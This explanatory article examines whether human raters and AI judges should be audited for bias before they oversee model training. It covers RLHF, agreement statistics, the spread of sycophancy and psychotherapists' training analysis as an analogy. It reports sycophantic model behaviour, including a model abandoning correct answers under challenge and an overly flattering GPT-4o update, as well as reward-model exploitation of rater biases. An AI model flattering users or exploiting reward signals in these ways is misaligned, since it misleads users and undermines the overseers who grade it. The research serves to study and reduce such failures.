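# Should human raters and AI judges be audited for their own biases before overseeing models?

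## What an audit of an overseer would involve

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn much of their behavior from graded examples. Developers pay people to compare or score a model's answers, and increasingly use other language models to do the same. Both are overseers, meaning people or AI models whose judgments developers use to train, grade or approve another model. If an overseer's errors all lean in the same direction, the model being trained may learn that bias. Should developers audit overseers for bias before they start work, and what could an audit achieve?

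Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) report one such error in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to compare two chatbots' answers to an open-ended question. When GPT-3.5's answer came first, GPT-4 judged it more detailed and better. When they swapped the same two answers, GPT-4 picked the other one, so the order must have swayed at least one of the verdicts. People have comparable weaknesses. A rater in a hurry may accept a confidently worded answer as correct without checking it, a possibility that *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested experimentally.

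### From a preference label to a trained model

Human judgment usually shapes model behavior through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) illustrate this with a real pair of answers in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

1. Two models answer the same prompt. Here a user asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources.
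2. A human rater, called a labeler in this task, picks the better answer. The record of that choice is a preference label. In this case the Ramaphosa answer won.
3. Developers train a reward model on a large number of such labels. It gives every answer a score, and the scores should predict which answer labelers will prefer.
4. Developers adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started.

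The link between scores and choices in the third step is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that to 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them.

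A label doesn't record why the labeler chose an answer. The Ramaphosa answer was correct, but also longer and more careful, and nothing in the record shows which of these qualities decided the choice. If labelers choose the longer answer often enough, even where length adds nothing, a reward model can fit their labels better by giving longer answers higher scores. The fourth step then pushes the language model toward long answers. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train directly on the labels, but they have the same problem.

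An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of models. The developer writes a prompt containing the question, one or more answers and instructions, and the judge returns a verdict. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for reasoning first and then a score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In other set-ups, the judge picks the better of two answers or grades an answer against a reference solution. Language models are now the main method of automatic evaluation for many language tasks, according to *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026). Public leaderboards use their verdicts. An AI judge can also replace the labeler in the second step above, in which case its biases enter training instead of the labeler's.

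### Bias, noise and differences in values

Suppose an answer deserves 6 points out of 10. Four careless raters give it 4, 5, 7 and 8. Each score is wrong, but the average is 6. Four other raters favor long answers, and this answer is long, so they give it 7, 8, 7 and 8, which averages 7.5. The first group's errors are noise, which averaging reduces. The second group's errors are bias. They all go in the same direction, so a thousand more raters with the same preference would still average 7.5. The biased raters also agree with each other more closely than the careless ones do.

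The same arithmetic holds for preference labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers labelers whose judgment shifts under strain. In one example, strained labelers produce a fifth of all labels, and strain raises their chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by 15 percentage points. The overall preference for that kind of answer then rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%, and collecting more labels doesn't reduce the shift. These numbers are illustrative, and the real ones are unknown.

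Whether a judge's bias skews the results depends partly on how the developer organizes the work. If one model's answers always come first, a judge that favors the first answer will inflate that model's results. Randomizing the order, which Zheng and colleagues suggest for large evaluations, turns this bias into noise because it then helps each model about equally often.

Raters can disagree without any of them making an error. *CleanRM* (2026) contrasts a case where an answer violates an explicit instruction, which makes the preference clear, with a case where one answer offers more practical help and the other more empathy. Reasonable people can choose differently in the second case. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar disagreement between two psychiatrists who graded how well chatbots made their own limits clear. One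 wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, while the other was satisfied if the chatbot did not pose as a therapist and suggested professional help. More practice with the rating scale would not settle which of them is right.

The three are hard to tell apart in ordinary ratings. The French government runs compar:IA, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, and the paper *compar:IA* (2026) concedes that the pull of a long or confident style is difficult to separate from what users really prefer. Length can also be a fair sign of quality. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgmentBench* that attention to edge cases in legal work may take more words.

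To test for bias, auditors need pairs of items that differ only in a feature that shouldn't affect the judgment. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to inflate a one-line answer on the benefits of exercise (a healthier heart, stronger muscles, less stress) into a long sentence with much the same content. A rater who repeatedly picks inflated versions is rewarding padding. To check for noise, auditors need to present the same item twice. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* combines the two checks for AI judges. It reverses the scoring scale, converts the scores back, and checks whether they differ from the original scores by more than plain repeats do, which would suggest bias.

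No such test exists for values. Somebody has to decide whether the model should follow the average preference, a particular group's preference, or each user's own. An auditor who skips this decision may end up removing raters for holding a minority view.

### Measuring agreement

Where several overseers grade the same items, an audit can begin with raw agreement, the share of items on which two of them give the same verdict. Raw agreement flatters. Two labelers who toss coins to choose between answers will still agree half the time. Cohen's kappa takes this luck out:

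kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 80% of the pairs and chance would give 50%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would give, and a negative value means less. Chance agreement rises when one verdict is much more common than the other. Two raters who each mark 90% of answers as safe will agree 82% of the time even if they mark at random, so for them 80% agreement gives a kappa of about −0.1. Krippendorff's alpha applies a similar correction to any number of raters and to graded scales.

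For numerical scores, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation that comes from real differences between the items. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent. An effect size (g) is the difference between two groups, such as trained and untrained raters, divided by the spread of their scores. An effect size of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

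Kappa, alpha and the ICC measure inter-rater reliability, or how consistent raters are with one another, but consistent raters can all be wrong. Yang and colleagues warn that raters may converge on surface cues that have little to do with quality. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, make the same point about AI judges, which can agree because they share a bias. Low agreement doesn't prove bias, since noise or a difference in values can also produce it. To find a shared bias, an auditor needs a reference from outside the group, either gold labels (judgments treated as correct) or doctored pairs like the one about exercise.

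Raters who share leanings also provide less independent information than their number suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200, where a tenth of the variation in judgments comes from differences between groups. Together, these raters provide as much independent information as about 48 unconnected raters.

### Four kinds of audit

Screening is the most familiar kind of audit. Candidates grade test items, and only those who pass may work as overseers. For AI judges, DeShong and colleagues propose a sequence of tests that check whether the scores are complete and usable, whether they resemble those of established judges, whether the judge favors models from its own family, and whether another judge would have led to the same decision. Experts then spend time only on the judges that pass. Because screening selects overseers without changing them, it depends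 on a supply of better candidates and fails if all the candidates have the same bias.

In self-examination, overseers look for their own leanings and try to guard against them. Psychoanalysis has a demanding version, the training analysis, which future analysts must undergo as patients. For AI judges, a few lines of text can be enough. Prompts in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) warn the judge about position bias, point out that either answer is equally likely to be the better one, and ask it to reconsider if it leans toward the first by default. This is easy to add and needs no gold labels, but it works only if the overseer acts on the warning.

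Calibration, or training to a standard, works through practice and feedback. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues had a 90-minute session in which they reviewed the scales, discussed what each point meant, rated practice items and talked over differences in their ratings. Calibration requires a standard that the trainer can defend. Its effects may also wear off. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists drift in labelers' judgments as a common source of error and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to counter it.

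The remaining kind leaves the overseers alone and corrects their scores. If an examiner marks half a point too high on average, the exam board can subtract half a point. Zheng and colleagues have the AI judge compare each pair of answers in both orders. They count a win only when the same answer wins both times, and record a tie if the verdict flips. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) had clinicians choose between two answers and also score each one for harmlessness and accuracy. Before ranking the models, they reversed any preference for an answer that scored lower on either count. This treats the safety scores as a better guide than the overall choice, which is reasonable in medicine but still a value judgment. Correction also requires the bias to stay steady enough after it is measured for the adjustment to remain accurate.

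Evidence that one kind of audit works does little to show that the others do. Calibration might not make a severe examiner more lenient, even if the examiner's marks are easy to adjust, and a rater could describe their own bias accurately and still show it.

### The case for auditing first

The argument for auditing overseers before they start rests on four claims:

1. Overseers' biases reach the model.
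2. Auditors can detect these biases beforehand.
3. Detecting them leads to their reduction.
4. The reduction improves the model.

The first claim is plausible given how reward models work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes how tired or unmotivated raters might default to preferring longer answers, a preference that the reward model would learn and later training would exploit. Researchers have raised a similar worry about sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. The claim is strongest for leanings that many overseers share, since a few biased labelers may have little effect in a large pool, and opposite leanings may cancel out. Agreement statistics also miss these shared leanings.

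The second claim calls for an audit beforehand, which could miss some biases. If strain shifts a labeler's judgment, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect, a test on the first morning will miss the shift. People may also take more care when they know somebody is testing them. An AI judge does not get tired, but developers replace models often, and an audit of one version may not hold for the next. Monitoring would make more sense than an entrance test for biases that appear only during the work.

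The third claim's requirements depend on the kind of audit. Self-examination and calibration have to change how the overseer judges. Screening has to identify a less biased replacement, and score correction has to estimate the size of the bias accurately.

The fourth claim is about the trained model, so better test results for overseers cannot establish it. As Liu and colleagues explain, a reward model may predict existing labels well and still give misleading scores once training optimizes against it, because training pushes the model being trained toward answers unlike those the labelers saw. Removing one bias may also leave a worse one in place. An audit costs money that could have paid for more labels or a second check on each verdict, so it has to do better than those alternatives.

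Each of the later cases tests one or more of these claims. Studies of psychotherapists, managers and examiners can show whether people who judge others have detectable biases and whether examination, training or correction reduces them. Evidence about what happens to an AI model has to come from preference labelers and AI judges. Psychotherapy is a loose analogy, since a therapist treats a patient over months while a labeler may spend two minutes on a pair of answers. Results from therapists can only suggest what to look for in AI raters.

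## Sycophancy: how raters' shared leanings reach a model

Sycophancy is the best documented leaning that raters may pass on to models. If a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that the answer is probably yes, a sycophantic model agrees instead of explaining that muscle can shrink but doesn't become fat. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI rolled back an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after the model became so flattering that it was unreliable.

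Researchers often blame raters for sycophancy. To support that explanation, they need evidence that raters prefer agreeable answers even when the user is wrong, and that training turns that preference into model behavior. There is evidence for both, but it is weaker than the explanation's popularity suggests.

### Do raters prefer agreement?

Much of the explanation comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic. The study begins by showing that five AI assistants, all trained with human feedback, tended to defer to users. Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answer.

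To see whether raters had encouraged this, they took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature counted when the others were equal:

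probability that raters prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(sum of weight × feature))

A feature is +1 if answer A has more of it, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. The fitted weights predicted 71.3% of choices in new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, although an authoritative tone sometimes mattered more. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful answers.

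In a second experiment, crowdworkers saw a user's misconception and two replies, one that corrected it with an explanation and one that endorsed it persuasively. The workers usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognize. The reward model used to train Claude 2 had itself learned partly from human labels, and it did worse. It scored the persuasive endorsement above a correction without an explanation for 95% of the 266 misconceptions, and above an explained correction for 45% of the hardest ones.

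This was a severe test, because the researchers had used a reward model to help pick each false reply from 4,096 attempts, and the workers couldn't look anything up. Some workers may have chosen the false reply because it convinced them, even if they had no leaning toward agreement. An audit would need to separate these causes, since a rater who lacks knowledge needs a reference source rather than a warning about flattery.

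The regression also leaves open whether agreement was justified, since users are often right and a good answer then agrees with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim was valid before scoring how far the answers endorsed it. The grader matched the majority verdict of three human labelers on 92% of 299 test items. The researchers applied it to three sets of human preference data and calculated the gap between how often the preferred answer was the more validating one and how often it was the less validating one.

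| Dataset | Who chose the answers | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | Crowdworkers imagining they had written the request | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public comparison site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally validating. The crowdworkers behind hh-rlhf mostly rewarded agreement that users deserved. Chatbot Arena users heavily rewarded agreement even with mistaken moral claims, while Community Alignment annotators slightly penalized agreement with such claims. The datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that answered them, so the raters may not explain the contrast. Even so, a pool's overall preference for agreement is a poor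 guide to what its members do when the user is wrong, so an audit for sycophancy has to include such cases.

Raters' preferences also depend on the type of agreement. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones. They were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem, though accepting it is arguably more harmful.

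Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that if most claims in a dataset are valid, raters who reward only deserved agreement may still teach a model that agreement in general earns reward. An audit would find nothing wrong with those raters. The remedy would be to rebalance the data to include enough cases where the user is mistaken.

### From a shifted label to a shifted model

Suppose that some raters do have a leaning. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show how it would pass through training. They have strained raters in mind, but the arithmetic is the same for any cause. Let p be the chance that an unaffected rater picks a certain kind of answer. A fraction f of the labels comes from affected raters, whose chance is higher by δ (delta). The average preference in the data is then:

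(1 − f) × p + f × (p + δ) = p + f × δ

The result doesn't depend on the number of labels. In the earlier example of strained labelers, f is 0.20 and δ is 0.15, which gives the 3-point shift from 50% to 53%.

The reward model converts this preference into scores. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between two answers' scores equals the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. The gap is zero when raters choose each answer half the time. If the answer that affected raters like wins 53% of comparisons, it scores ln(0.53 / 0.47), or about 0.12 points, higher.

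Training then acts on that gap. If it reaches its theoretical optimum, the shift multiplies the odds of the favored answer over the other one by:

e^(change in score gap / penalty strength)

The penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk don't give its strength, so this example uses 0.1. The exponent is then 0.12 / 0.1 = 1.2, and the odds of the favored answer rise by a factor of about 3.3. A model that started out giving the two answers equally often would now give the favored one 77% of the time. With a penalty strength of 1, it would give that answer 53% of the time, as often as the raters favored it. A weak penalty can therefore turn a slight majority among raters into a strong tendency in the model.

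This calculation covers one pair of answers and assumes that the reward model fits the labels exactly. A language model can answer a prompt in countless ways, some agreeable and some not, and their rewards vary for many reasons. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens across all of them. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and treat training as a reweighting of the starting model's answers toward those with higher rewards. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers receive more of this extra weight, on average, than correcting ones. For light training, the result simplifies to:

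change in agreement ≈ p × (1 − p) × reward gap / penalty strength

Here p is the share of agreeing answers before training, and the reward gap is the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers. With p at 50%, a gap of 0.12 and a penalty strength of 1, agreement rises by 3 points, as in the example above. If the model almost always corrects its users and agrees only 2% of the time before training, the same gap adds about 0.2 points because there are few agreeing answers to reinforce.

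The reward gap comes from labels on pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' preferences, the gap is positive whenever the average log odds on these pairs favor agreement. The average can favor correction even when agreement wins most comparisons. For example, nine in ten agreeing answers might each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement would then win 54% of all comparisons, but the rare lopsided losses would pull the average log odds slightly below zero. Light training on these labels would make the model less sycophantic, although an auditor who only counted how often raters chose agreement would have predicted the opposite.

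Shapira and colleagues also checked the theory against public reward models trained on human preferences. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's previous answer, and had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then drew several answers to each prompt from a separate model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of draws grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and decreased on the others.

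The change was in the direction the theory predicts, and correction had the higher reward on most prompts. The 30% to 40% figure is less certain. The researchers got the two sets of replies by telling the model either to support the user or to put accuracy first, so the supportive replies may have earned some of their reward through an encouraging tone. The reward models were also small, with at most about 7 billion parameters.

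Shapira and colleagues also propose two ways to reduce sycophancy without changing raters' judgment. Developers could reduce the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief, though this requires software that reliably detects such agreement. They could also stop people from labeling answers to their own prompts. Raters who share a user's misconception tend to prefer the answer that repeats it, and raters who wrote the prompt share all of the user's misconceptions because they are the user. Shapira and colleagues offer the second idea as a conjecture and don't test it.

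### How much preference training adds

Sharma and colleagues had already found that training's effect on sycophancy varied. Two forms declined when they used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of several answers, but some forms increased during reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, which suggested that earlier stages of training had contributed.

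*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training, using three sycophancy benchmarks. Before preference training, the models went through supervised fine-tuning, in which they learned to imitate example answers. By the end of that stage, every model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five.

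This seriously challenges the idea that raters are the main source of sycophancy, but it offers little direct evidence about human raters. For at least two of the three models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the preference labels came largely from AI judges or from a rule based on model size. Many of the example answers came from larger models that had gone through preference training, so human leanings could have entered through them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this route.

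Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked OLMo 3 factual questions that it could answer correctly and then challenged its answers. The model abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards. On the benchmark most like this one, Yang and colleagues had measured a rise of only 3.3 points for the same stage, so the choice of test makes a large difference to the measured effect.

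In nearly half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, an answer from a large model automatically counted as better than one from a much smaller model. The large model happened to be 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one. When Blank and colleagues retrained OLMo 3 on these pairs alone, its sycophancy rate reached 35%. When they reversed the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%.

The preference pairs looked harmless. Almost no conversations in the dataset showed a user disputing a fact. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was labeled the better one only 10.6% of the time. Blank and colleagues searched for the pairs most likely to be responsible, using a technique that had worked for another unwanted behavior. Removing up to 60,000 of these pairs did not reduce the sycophancy. The signal seems to have been spread thinly over the whole dataset.

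The result shows that a model can pick up a bias from preference labels that look reasonable one at a time. An audit of individual judgments could miss such a bias, so auditors would also have to test the trained model. No human rater chose those labels, however, so the result can't show that human leanings spread in the same way.

### Why a larger pool may not help

If raters' leanings were independent and pointed in different directions, a large pool would average them out. Raters often work for the same contractor, however, with the same instructions, schedules and material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a formula from survey research to show what such connections do to the information in a pool. For groups of n raters who each provide one label, with a correlation of ρ (rho) between members of the same group:

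design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

The design effect is the factor by which the correlation inflates the variance of the pool's average. In a group of 200, each rater is correlated with 199 others, so a correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9. Dividing 1,000 raters by 20.9 gives the 48 independent raters mentioned earlier.

| Correlation within groups | Design effect | Equivalent independent raters | Typical error of a 50% preference | Shift from f = 0.20, δ = 0.15 |
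|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 3 points |
| 0.1 | 20.9 | 48 | 7.2 points | 3 points |
| 0.2 | 40.8 | 25 | 10 points | 3 points |

The shift is 3 points in every row, but correlation affects how precisely an auditor can measure it. With 1,000 independent raters, a 3-point shift is almost twice the typical error, so an auditor might notice it. With the equivalent of 48 independent raters, the same shift is less than half the typical error, and an auditor would easily mistake it for chance.

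Hiring more people into the same groups barely helps. If each of the five groups grows to 400, the pool doubles to 2,000 raters but provides only as much information as about 49 independent raters. Adding five new groups of 200 under different conditions instead would raise that number to about 96. An auditor therefore learns more from the number of separate contractors and work sites that supplied the labels than from the number of people. AI judges can also have correlated errors, which limits how much a panel improves on a single judge.

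The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has measured it directly for preference labelers, although studies of other groups have found that such correlations can be substantial.

### Raters under strain

Sycophancy involves agreeing with what the user believes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a different leaning that raters might share, caused by their working conditions. Labelers may read about abuse, violence or self-harm for hours, under time pressure and with little support. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that under this strain, labelers start to favor comforting answers, which acknowledge feelings at once, validate them unconditionally, mirror the user's emotions and delay practical advice.

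Strain could affect the preference labels people give. A labeler might see distressing prompts during preference work, or might still feel the effects of another assignment, such as classifying harmful content. The evidence that this kind of work is stressful comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling. Little is public about preference labeling, and no one has tested whether strain changes what labelers reward.

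It leads to five predictions:

1. The longer raters have been exposed to distressing content, the more they prefer unconditional validation.
2. Models trained on their labels show the comforting style most strongly on prompts about trauma, loneliness or attachment, and least on neutral questions.
3. Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts and converge on neutral ones.
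4. When a user is distressed, affected models give more validation relative to advice or referrals.
5. On prompts where a model might either refuse or offer support, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, affected models lean toward support.

Only the first prediction is about raters, and testing it requires records that AI companies and their contractors keep private. The others are about the finished models and could come true for other reasons. For example, a company may have made its model warm on purpose. If warmth rose equally on every kind of prompt, that would count against the strain hypothesis.

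The proposed audit works from outside the company. It uses 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness and attachment, neutral information, and borderline safety cases. Auditors collect at least five answers per prompt from each model and repeat the run without the developer-style instructions that normally precede a conversation. Software then measures features such as how early validation appears and how much clinical language an answer contains. It also sorts sentences into moves that validate, ask questions or redirect the user toward help, and calculates:

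validation ratio = (validating moves + 1) / (redirecting moves + 1)

An answer with five validating moves and one redirecting move scores 6 / 2 = 3. Replies written by people on peer-support forums provide an imperfect comparison, because they often validate a lot and redirect little.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot on three successive versions of Tülu 3. They will rely on the software's classifications only if these agree with independent annotations at a kappa above 0.6. The pilot can show whether the measurements are reliable and whether preference training strengthens the comforting style. It can't test the hypothesis about human strain, because GPT-4o supplied the new preference ratings for Tülu 3. If preference training does strengthen the style, it may have passed from GPT-4o to Tülu 3 with no human rater involved at that step.

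Auditors with access to the records could test the hypothesis directly by checking whether individual raters' choices drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts, and whether many raters change at the same time. They would have to rule out changes in the prompts, the models and the rating instructions as causes. If raters' preferences were stable after accounting for those changes, that would weaken the hypothesis. Researchers could also run a controlled experiment comparing raters under stressful and neutral conditions, which would need ethical review because it could harm participants.

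If the hypothesis is right, a check at hiring would come too early to catch the problem. The usual check on a reward model would miss it too, because developers often compare the model's predictions with held-back labels that the same strained raters may have produced. Auditors would have to mix test pairs into the ordinary work at different times of day over several months, then compare each rater's choices with that person's earlier ones. Comparing raters with their colleagues would not be enough, since a whole team working under the same conditions could shift together.

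## Psychotherapists who undergo therapy themselves

For about a century, psychoanalytic institutes have required candidates to undergo a training analysis, in which a senior analyst treats them, often for several years. One purpose is to uncover personal conflicts that could distort how the candidate understands other people. Many other schools of psychotherapy expect trainees to have personal therapy, usually for a shorter time. A requirement of 40 or more sessions is common in many European countries, according to *Personal psychedelic experience of psychedelic therapists during training*.

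Both are forms of self-examination. Psychotherapy has relied on them for a long time, and researchers have repeatedly asked whether patients benefit.

### How the training analysis arose

An analyst tries to notice wishes and fears that patients can't acknowledge. In a 1912 paper of advice to physicians, Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, argued that analysts who have repressed such feelings in themselves have blind spots that limit what they can perceive in a patient. For example, an analyst who has never faced their own resentment of a parent might change the subject whenever a patient comes close to that feeling. The analyst wouldn't notice doing this, so somebody else has to help them see it. Edwards (2018), in *Counseling and Psychology Student Experiences of Personal Therapy*, quotes a historical account of the early training analysis, which was meant to leave the trainee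 with "no blind spots" when analyzing patients.

The attitude Freud wanted did not come easily to doctors. De Mijolla's *Recommendations to Physicians Practising Psychoanalysis*, an encyclopedia entry on Freud's 1912 paper, explains that their training and experience had accustomed them to a more active role.

The first analysts had no training analysis. Ernest Jones, an early follower of Freud, joked that the first training analysis was a series of walks Max Eitingon took with Freud around Vienna. Freud credited the Zurich group around Carl Jung with first raising the question of analysis for future analysts. After the First World War, the Berlin Psychoanalytic Institute began to require at least a year of it. The International Psychoanalytical Association made it a general requirement in 1922, with strong support from the Hungarian analyst Sándor Ferenczi. Half a century later, it was not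 unusual for a candidate to spend fifteen years in a double training analysis.

In 1937, Freud advised analysts to return to treatment periodically, according to *Moving Away from Understanding*, a dissertation on therapists' personal therapy.

The Berlin arrangement, often called the Eitingon model, makes the analysis part of the institute's own program. The French model doesn't distinguish a training analysis from any other, and candidates have theirs before they begin training, mostly independently of the institute. The international association later accepted this model alongside the older one. The difference affects how openly a candidate can speak, because an analyst with ties to the institute may seem to be an examiner as well as a therapist.

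### How self-knowledge should help patients

Personal therapy is supposed to help therapists recognize countertransference, their own emotional reactions to a patient. Freud introduced the term in 1910, and therapists still disagree about which reactions it covers. If a patient criticizes a therapist who is sensitive to rejection, the therapist might turn cold or try to win the patient back with reassurance. A therapist who recognizes the feeling can pause and perhaps ask whether other people in the patient's life react the same way.

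Personal therapy can help patients by this route only if it makes therapists better at managing their reactions and this improves treatment. Three linked meta-analyses from 2018 pooled studies of the later steps. They report correlations on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship.

| Relationship | Studies | Participants | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
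| Countertransference reactions and patient outcome | 14 | 973 | −0.16 | −0.30 to −0.03 |
| Managing countertransference and having such reactions | 13 | 1,065 | −0.27 | −0.43 to −0.10 |
| Managing countertransference and patient outcome | 9 | 392 | 0.39 | 0.17 to 0.60 |

All three correlations have the expected sign. But if good management helped only by reducing countertransference reactions, the correlation between management and outcome should be roughly the product of the other two, −0.27 × −0.16, or about 0.04. The observed correlation is nine times as large. Therapists who manage their reactions well may also be more skilled in other ways, or people may rate a therapist's self-control more highly when the treatment is going well. Results varied considerably between the studies in each analysis, and none of the three analyses tested whether personal therapy improves management.

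Individual studies are mixed as well. In *The professional and personal characteristics of effective psychotherapists*, Heinonen and Nissen-Lie reviewed 31 studies of traits that therapists bring to treatment. In one, student therapists at an American counseling center who managed countertransference better had better results, but the therapists and their supervisors rated those results themselves. In a Norwegian study where patients rated their own distress, therapists who reported more skill in using their emotional reactions in treatment had worse results with severely distressed patients. Therapists can evidently be confident that they read their own reactions well when they don't, and a program of self-examination could increase that confidence without making them more accurate.

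### Do patients do better?

Reviewers have looked for evidence that therapists' own therapy benefits their patients for more than 40 years. *Personal therapy for therapists* (1981) found too little research to draw firm conclusions. A 1998 review, which covered three earlier reviews, found little or no evidence that patients did better when their therapist had been in therapy, or had had more of it. Murphy and colleagues cite that conclusion in *A systematic review and meta-synthesis of the qualitative research into mandatory personal psychotherapy* and treat the question as still unsettled.

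Two Norwegian reviews reached similar conclusions. Paulsen and Peel (2013), in *Betydningen av terapeutens egenterapi*, reported that most therapists have had therapy and believe it helped them, but that research did not support the claim that it makes them more effective. They still considered the practice partly justified, because some studies suggested that it helps develop qualities associated with good results. Moe and Thimm (2020), in *Personal therapy and the personal therapist*, likewise found that the benefits therapists report, such as greater empathy, match the known qualities of effective therapists. Yet in the studies they reviewed, personal therapy showed no correlation with patients' treatment and no effect on it. They considered these results inconclusive because the studies had small samples and inadequate controls.

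*Moving Away from Understanding* summarizes a 2009 study in which therapists who had been in therapy reported fewer disagreements with their clients and felt more comfortable with them. But their clients rated the working relationship no more highly than other therapists' clients did, so an evaluation that asked only the therapists would have found a benefit that the clients' ratings did not show.

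The quality of a therapist's own therapy may matter more than its length. One study at a university-based clinic followed 14 trainee therapists who treated 54 outpatients. The length of a trainee's own therapy was not significantly related to how the trainee or the patient rated their alliance, or to how many sessions the patient attended. But trainees who reported a stronger alliance with their own therapist had patients who rated the outcome of treatment more highly.

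This result is interesting but fragile. The researchers tested several relationships, and another pointed the opposite way. The more helpful trainees had found their own therapy, the lower they rated their alliances with patients. With only 14 therapists, a correlation between therapists' traits and their average results has to reach about 0.53 to pass the usual test of significance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Trainees who form trusting relationships easily may do so both as patients and as therapists, whatever they learn from therapy. The researchers suggested that the therapist's general psychological health might be a simpler explanation.

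Self-selection also affects most comparisons between therapists who have had therapy and those who haven't. Surveys cited in *Hvordan bruker terapeuter egenterapi?* (Råbu and Moltu, 2025) found that more than 80% of therapists have been patients. The minority who haven't may differ from the rest in training, money, age or attitude. Therapists who seek help may also be unhappier than their colleagues, which would make therapy look less useful than it is. Or they may be more committed to their work, which would make it look more useful. Most of the Norwegian therapists in Råbu and Moltu's own research had sought treatment because they needed it, some for anxiety, depression or anorexia.

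When a program requires every trainee to have therapy, trainees no longer choose whether to have it, but the program also has no untreated trainees for comparison. Researchers could compare programs that have this rule with programs that don't, though the programs will usually also differ in their theory, teachers and students.

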